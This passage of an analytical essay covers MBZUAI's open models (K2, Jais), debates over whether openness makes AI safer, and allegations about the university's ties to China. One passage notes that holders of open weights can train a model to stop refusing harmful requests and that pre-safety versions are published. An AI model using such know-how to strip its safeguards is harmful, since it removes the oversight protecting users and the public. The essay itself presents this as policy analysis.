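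K2-V2 still isn't fully transparent. Its training data include about 950 billion words of questions and answers that a Mistral model wrote from TxT360 documents, and Mistral hasn't disclosed what that model was trained on. If the model had memorized test questions, it could have reproduced them in reworded form in K2-V2's data. Outsiders can search the published text for these questions, but reworded versions are harder to find than exact copies.

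They also have to trust that the published data are complete. A dishonest developer could train on test questions and leave them out of the release. In principle, someone with the optimizer states could catch this by starting from one checkpoint, training on the next chunk of published data and checking whether the result matches the next checkpoint. For most purposes, it is much easier to test the model on new questions, as MathArena does, and this also works for closed models.

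### K2 Horizon and its rivals

MBZUAI's latest release is K2 Horizon, a family of six models that came out on September 3, 2026. MBZUAI (2026) called it the largest fully open release in AI history and announced that every model came with its weights, code, training data and methodology. But in the model card for the largest one, *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, the university's Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) wrote that it had released the final checkpoint and that the intermediate checkpoints, data and training code "will be released". IFM's *K2-Horizon-MoVA-36B-A4B*, the card for a smaller model, has the same wording. IFM also promises "training data/recipe" in the cards, which allows it to describe some of the data instead of publishing them. By the project's own standard, a model with only its final weights available is an open-weight model, even if its developer plans to release more.

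Horizon is much closer to the leading open-weight models than Amber was, so full transparency evidently doesn't have to leave a model years behind. The largest version has 375 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion for each token. In October 2026 it scored 31 on a combined index of difficult tests, against a median of 18 for large open-weight models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B*. But GLM 5.2, a Chinese model twice Horizon's size, beat it on 14 of the 17 tests for which IFM published both models' results. Some of the margins were tiny, but on a test of research-level physics GLM 5.2 scored 20.9% and Horizon 8.6%.

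### Does openness make AI safer?

At Davos, Xing described openness as "almost like a responsibility" for researchers. He said people can use, study and improve a published model. He doesn't consider any technology evil in itself. In his view, the harm comes from people who misuse it, and "by closing source it, you don't actually stop that." He concluded that the benefits of openness outweigh the drawbacks.

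Outsiders can study these models, as the Amber experiment shows, but *Crystal* (2024), a later paper on CrystalCoder, goes further and calls LLM360's models "fully auditable" because all of their data are public. The web portion of K2-V2's data alone has about 3.5 trillion words. Reading it at 250 words a minute without stopping would take more than 26,000 years. Computers can search it quickly, but somebody has to know what to search for, and we can't tell what a model learned even from a complete list of its training data. Xing himself had that worry about "monster models" in 2021. Much safety testing also needs only the weights, or just the ability to send a model questions.

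The K2 Think dispute is good evidence that scrutiny finds faults. Outsiders compared public training data with public tests and found an overlap that the developers had missed or ignored. But the fault they found was an inflated score, which is easy to correct. A dangerous model is harder to correct once thousands of people have downloaded it, because they can keep using the old version.

Finding a fault doesn't guarantee that the developer will fix it before release, either. MBZUAI reported that in its tests K2 Think V2 behaved safely at least 97% of the time in three of four broad areas, including violence and misinformation. In the fourth, which covers privacy and physical safety, the rate was 83%, and MBZUAI rated the risk "Critical". The model also refused only 89.5% of requests to write code that exploits security flaws. MBZUAI deserves credit for publishing these results, but it released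 the weights despite them.

Closing a model can reduce misuse, though Xing is right that it doesn't stop it. A company with a closed model can refuse requests, watch for abuse, close accounts and withdraw a faulty version. Those measures often fail, but a developer that publishes the weights gives up nearly all of them. People who have the weights can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. With LLM360's models they may not need to, because the project also publishes versions from before any safety training. AmberSafe, for example, is a separate model, and anyone can use the original Amber instead.

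Xing also asked the Davos audience whether they would feel safer with one carmaker in the world or with 10 or 100. Most people would want more than one, but that is an argument for competition rather than openness, since carmakers compete without publishing their designs. Carmakers can also recall a car with faulty brakes, which the developer of an open model can't do once people have downloaded it.

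Liu and colleagues made the more careful argument that releasing K2-65B added no risk because better open-weight models, such as Llama 3, were already available. This is convincing for a model that is clearly behind, since a criminal has little reason to choose it. But the argument gets weaker as the project succeeds, and whoever releases the most capable open model can't use it at all. *K2-V2*, however, argues that a transparent model has to be powerful to be of much value to researchers. Both arguments are reasonable, but LLM360 can't rely fully on both, because a model good enough to teach researchers something new about advanced AI may also be good enough to help someone do harm.

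Yoshua Bengio's objection at Davos was about this kind of model. He has promoted open source throughout his career, and he said that the open models of the time did more good than harm, for both safety and access. But he argued that nobody should publish the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, and that once an AI can design such a virus, "we should not just give it to everyone." Xing's control points might still stop someone from making the virus, but safety would depend on laboratories and suppliers that the model's developer doesn't control.

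To avoid concentrating power, Bengio suggested putting a small number of dangerous systems under decentralized control, and cited nuclear treaties and the European Union as precedents. Yejin Choi, who also wants AI to be "for all humans", supported open source "for the time being", mainly because sharing knowledge helps countries and organizations that can't afford huge data centers. Xing could fairly say that no treaty of the kind Bengio wants exists, whereas open models already give people an alternative to the big companies. But a developer that has released the weights of a dangerous model can't take them back, while a government that has given too few people access to a model can widen access later.

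A developer can publish a model's training data, logs and test results without releasing its weights. Outsiders can then look for contamination, bias and careless work, but they don't get a working model. Someone could use the data and code to train a copy, but that is expensive. Repeating K2-V2's main training run would take about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, or roughly five months on 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, while downloading the finished weights takes a few hours at most.

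Withholding the weights does limit research, because experiments like the one on Amber need the checkpoints as well as the data. A developer could get most of the research benefit by publishing everything for its small models and deciding separately, after testing, whether to release the weights of its most capable one. K2 Horizon was well suited to this approach because its six models share most of their design and training methods, but MBZUAI released the final weights of all six on the same day.

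## The UAE's role in AI and the dispute over ties to China

Xing also supports open models for political reasons. He thinks a small, rich country such as the UAE should do its own AI research and gain influence by sharing the results. In September 2023 he told an Abu Dhabi government department that a research university lets the country "stay in the game while growing independence and self-sufficiency", according to MBZUAI's *In a wide-ranging discussion with Abu Dhabi’s Department of Community Development* (2023). He contrasted this with investing in a start-up, where people expect quick returns.

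In July 2025 he put it differently to Goldman, an American reporter, saying that the UAE is a "strong island" of US alignment in the Middle East and that his university is an "ambassador center" for American research norms, by which he meant open source, intellectual freedom and scientific transparency. He said the United States needs institutions like his if it wants influence in AI, and that otherwise other countries will set the direction.

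In MBZUAI's *Q&A with Eric Xing* (2024), Xing called the university a "neutral, safe platform" for collaboration and also stressed the UAE's "strong alignment with the United States". The UAE can be both independent and aligned with Washington until Washington asks for something the UAE doesn't want to give, such as cutting off Chinese partners.

The university's record on American norms is mixed too. It publishes far more about its models than most American companies do, but its intellectual freedom is harder to vouch for because a state-appointed board supervises its president. In *Silicon Oasis*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, the pseudonymous Masa Rick advised prospective students who value academic freedom to look first at how New York University's Abu Dhabi campus had fared.

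### Jais and the shortage of Arabic text

Jais is the best example of what a country can gain from building its own model. Arabic has more than 400 million speakers, but the language models of early 2023 handled it badly, partly because developers had so little Arabic text. English collections ran to two trillion tokens. In *Jais and Jais-chat*, Sahu, Jia and colleagues (2023) assembled what they called the largest Arabic collection to date. It had 72 billion tokens, including 18 billion they had machine-translated from English.

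Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, made the problem worse. The tokenizer for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, splits the average English word into 1.1 tokens and the average Arabic word into 4.2. A model that takes in 2,048 tokens at a time can therefore process about 1,870 English words but only 490 Arabic ones, and each Arabic word takes more computation. The Jais team trained its own tokenizer on equal amounts of both languages, which reduced the average to 1.05 tokens per Arabic word.

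A common rule of thumb is to use about 20 training tokens per parameter, so a model with 13 billion parameters needs about 260 billion. The team had less Arabic text than that, so it repeated the text 1.6 times to get 116 billion tokens, then added 232 billion tokens of English and 46 billion of computer code. Small test models got worse at Arabic when the team added English, but larger ones got better. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on twice as much English as Arabic beat a 30-billion-parameter model trained on Arabic alone, presumably because much of what a model learns about the world and reasoning carries over between languages.

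On Arabic tests of knowledge, reasoning and bias, the chat version of Jais averaged 48.4%. The best earlier open model, BLOOMz, got 42.9%, and random guessing would get 33.6%. BLOOMz was about half the size of Jais, but a smaller Jais with 6.7 billion parameters still scored 46.4%. In English, Jais nearly tied with Meta's Llama 2 chat model of the same size (57.3% to 57.7%). The team also translated the 80 Vicuna questions into Arabic and had GPT-4 grade the answers. ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude each beat Jais by around 400 points out of 4,000, and Jais did especially badly at math and coding. In 2023, ChatGPT was the better choice for an Arabic speaker who only wanted the best answers, but Jais had the advantage that an Arab company or ministry could run it on its own machines.

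Three organizations built the model. Of the paper's 31 authors, 14 were at MBZUAI, 10 at Inception, which belongs to the Abu Dhabi conglomerate G42, and seven at Cerebras, a California chip company. Xing is listed last, a place that usually goes to a senior researcher, so his place there is weak evidence that he designed anything himself. Inception's *Jais Family Model Card*, which covers a later set of 20 models, some adapted from Llama 2, lists Inception and Cerebras, but not MBZUAI, as the developers.

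MBZUAI returned for Jais 2, which the three partners announced in December 2025 (MBZUAI (2025)). They trained versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters from scratch, using 624 billion Arabic tokens. According to *Jais 2* (2026), the larger version averaged 79.4% on six Arabic tests, compared with 74.2% for Llama 3.3 70B, the best of the other open models in the comparison. Llama 3.3 was a year old when Jais 2 was announced, and the comparison included no model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Dialects are still scarce in the data. The team collected text in 17 varieties of spoken Arabic, but it came to about 600 million tokens, or 0.1% of the Arabic total.

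Jais also reflects the limits of the culture it was made for. The 2023 team trained it to decline to discuss certain aspects of religion and politics. Xing has said that censorship is one of the things holding back Chinese AI, but it isn't obvious how to distinguish cultural sensitivity from censorship in a model that a state-backed company and a state university built together.

### How a model can be open and sovereign

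Officials and companies often describe models like Jais as sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country can build and run without depending on foreign suppliers for the model. Preslav Nakov, an MBZUAI professor who co-wrote the first Jais paper, told Khaleej Times in *UAE launches largest Arabic AI model; here's what Jais 2 can do* that sovereign models allow the Arab world "to lead rather than follow". When the UAE releases such a model for anyone to download, it keeps its own copy but gives up exclusive use and any control over what others do with the model.

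Other countries gain some sovereignty as well. Morocco could run Jais 2 in a ministry without sending documents abroad and train it further on Moroccan Arabic, and nobody abroad could switch it off. But because Jais 2 is an open-weight model, Morocco would still rely on Abu Dhabi for the next version. A fully transparent release, with the data and code, would give Morocco a better chance of building its own.

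The UAE has the same problem with chips. The first Jais team trained its model on Condor Galaxy 1, a supercomputer in Santa Clara, California, that Cerebras built with G42. The Jais 2 team used that machine and a second one like it, then finished training on Nvidia chips. If Washington cut off access, the UAE would keep the weights of its existing models and could run them on hardware it already owns. But it would struggle to train larger ones, so it needs American permission to build their successors.

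### "There is no AI war"

Xing's belief that the United States leads China in AI helps explain his choice of partner. "There is no AI war," he told Goldman, because the United States is "way ahead in ideas, in people, and in the innovation environment." He said that censorship, limited hardware and a weaker culture of bottom-up innovation hold China back. He added that many top AI engineers in America may be of Chinese origin, but that they became top engineers only after studying and working there.

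The United States can lead China in AI and still be competing with it, and American limits on chip exports make sense only if it is. The hardware part of Xing's argument still holds in late 2026, and the strongest models are also American. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centers has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

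His argument about people and ideas looks weaker. Masa Rick had already pointed out that DeepSeek succeeded with a small team from a few Chinese universities. The best open-weight models are now Chinese, so censorship evidently hasn't stopped Chinese companies from making models that people elsewhere want. Masa Rick also counted 25 scholars from mainland China among the 77 professors at MBZUAI, Xing's university. Of those 25, 14 had American doctorates, which fits what Xing said about where Chinese researchers train. But Masa Rick also argues that some came to Abu Dhabi to escape suspicion in the United States. If so, the United States is wasting part of its lead by driving away people it trained.

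The popularity of Chinese models in America ought to be an opportunity for MBZUAI. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customize, according to The Record's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairmen called this a security risk and wanted to bar the models from federal contract work.

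Anyone can download MBZUAI's K2 models, so a company worried about Beijing could switch to one. The first K2 Think would have been a poor choice because it was a modified Alibaba model. K2 Horizon doesn't have that problem, but it is weaker than the Chinese model GLM 5.2 on most tests, and companies that chose Chinese models for their quality may not want a weaker one. The chairmen also recommended building up American open models, not those of a friendly foreign state. They might also question how friendly the UAE is, since MBZUAI has had to answer questions about its own ties to China.

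### What the Jamestown Foundation found

In 2024, the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, published two articles by Cheryl Yu on MBZUAI. In the first, in China Brief, she wrote that the university posed a "high risk of technology transfer". Xing had accepted the title of "Zhongguancun Overseas Strategic Scientist" in 2017 from the head of a Beijing talent-recruitment agency. An arm of the Suzhou city government had invested in his company, Petuum. Several of the university's current and former trustees and advisers had Chinese honors or posts, including the investor Kai-Fu Lee, the computer scientist Andrew Yao, and Wanli Min, who had advised China's science ministry on AI.

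Yu also listed Chinese partners. MBZUAI had agreed to set up joint laboratories with IBT, a brain-health company, and BioMap, a biotechnology company founded by the head of Baidu. Huawei had provided computing services to some of the university's researchers. At the same time, the university had more than 800 Nvidia chips, including 400 A100s, which the United States doesn't allow companies to sell to China.

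The second article has stronger evidence. In *MBZUAI Partners With US Tech, Collaborates With PLA Scientists*, Yu (2024) documented joint papers with scientists at Chinese military institutions, including the National University of Defense Technology and the Academy of Military Sciences. She also found papers with all of the "Seven Sons of National Defense", seven universities under China's defense industry authority that are on a US trade blacklist. Her appendix lists 22 examples, 17 of which had Chinese funding. One MBZUAI professor, Mohsen Guizani, had written 31 papers with people at military-linked universities. Yu attributed none of the papers to Xing.

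Much of this work was on network security, connected devices and computer vision. Armies use all three, but so do hospitals and phone companies, and some of the papers had co-authors at Google, ETH Zurich or the University of Houston. Yu called the research "upstream of potential military applications". She said it was "plausible" that someone had used the university's American chips for work that helps the Chinese military, but she didn't identify a case.

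### Xing's replies

Xing wrote to the foundation after the first article, accusing it of "guilt-by-association". Six days after the second article, MBZUAI published a Q&A in which he repeated and extended his answers.

| Charge | Xing's reply | How far it answers the charge |
|---|---|---|
| His 2017 award ties him to Beijing | It was honorary, with no pay, travel or duties, and a Californian city co-sponsored the event | Fully, unless someone shows that he did something in return |
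| Trustees and advisers have Chinese ties | Yao has had no role since 2020, Min has no recorded attendance at a meeting, and Lee has posts all over the world | Mostly, but he doesn't discuss G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, or the first provost, Ling Shao |
| The university has chips banned for China | It bought them legally and controls who uses them, and foreign students at American universities have similar access | On legality, but not on who used them for what |
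| Partnerships with IBM and other US companies are a risk | They are standard, and US officials encourage them | Partly, since he describes no specific safeguards |
| US defense money supports his research | It pays for his work at Carnegie Mellon, and the funders know about both jobs | Fully |

Xing is right that some of the evidence is thin. In her first article, Yu counts honorary professorships held by Michael Brady of Oxford and Daniela Rus of MIT as possible connections to technology transfer. In her second, she mentions a researcher's bachelor's degree from 2013. Xing warned that this kind of suspicion could unfairly target people for their ethnicity or education, and listing undergraduate degrees does make that more likely.

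Xing did not mention Petuum's investors or the Chinese companies in either reply. He said that as president he had never discussed the university's policies, partners or sponsors with Beijing or with Chinese "state enterprises". But IBT, BioMap and Huawei are private companies, so his statement could be true without explaining the partnerships.

His answer on the joint papers is the least satisfactory. The letter promised a later response to further claims, and in the Q&A he said only that such affiliations and joint appearances are standard among top academics. That fairly describes a paper with someone at an ordinary Chinese university, but it doesn't explain why staff at a university that presents itself as an American ally worked with the Chinese military's own researchers, or whether anyone at MBZUAI had to approve it.

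Xing also said that the university's projects are open source. That is a good reply to a charge of secret dealing, because anyone can read the papers. But it does little to address the concern behind the American rules, which are meant to deny China computing power. A published paper doesn't show who had access to the chips, and the Chinese military can download an open model like anyone else.

### Later allegations and the American chip rules

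In June 2025, Exovera, an American company that sells intelligence analysis based on public sources, published *MBZUAI University Ties to China and Russia*. The report also linked two professors, Ivan Laptev and Maxim Panov, to Russian companies that it described as defense-related. Exovera warned that the UAE could become a "pass through" between American researchers and sanctioned organizations. In the summary, it says that Xing has academic and business connections in China but doesn't name them. Like Yu, Exovera described a route that technology could take but didn't show that any had taken it. Exovera also has a commercial reason to find foreign threats, since it sells research on them.

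The most serious allegation concerns G42, not the university. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Notes from the UAE*, American intelligence agencies learned in 2022 that G42 had allegedly provided Huawei with technology that the Chinese military then used to extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. The Washington research institute FDD (2025) noted that G42's role was unconfirmed. In 2023 the Biden administration pressed G42 to cut its ties with Chinese companies such as Huawei (Gordon 2023, *The UAE’s leading AI CEO addresses bombshell New York Times report*). G42 said in February 2024 that its investment arm had sold all its Chinese holdings, but Masa Rick reported that they had gone to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment company. G42's chief executive is still an MBZUAI trustee. Lee has left the board, but its current chairman, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, is also the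 UAE's presidential envoy to China.

American policy has nevertheless moved in the UAE's favor. Around President Trump's visit in May 2025, the two countries announced a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi that G42 would lead, with OpenAI as the first major tenant. Middle East Eye reported that some American officials were still worried about the UAE's closeness to China. On July 10, 2026, the Commerce Department let the UAE government and approved companies, including G42, import advanced AI chips without individual licenses (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). The UAE became the first Arab country in the trusted export category A:5, according to Ata (2026, *Major US boost for UAE*).

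The department also promised to "favorably review" applications involving MGX, the state AI fund whose directors sit on the university's board. Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded that the commerce secretary testify about the security risks. MGX had paid for a $2 billion investment with a digital currency issued by a company linked to the Trump family, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026).

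Freifeld reported that the reasons for the new rule were the UAE's help against Iran, its trade with the United States and its investments there. Xing could cite the rule as proof that Washington trusts the UAE, but none of these reasons shows that the technology is safe from China. The reasons can also change, and a later administration could require licenses again.
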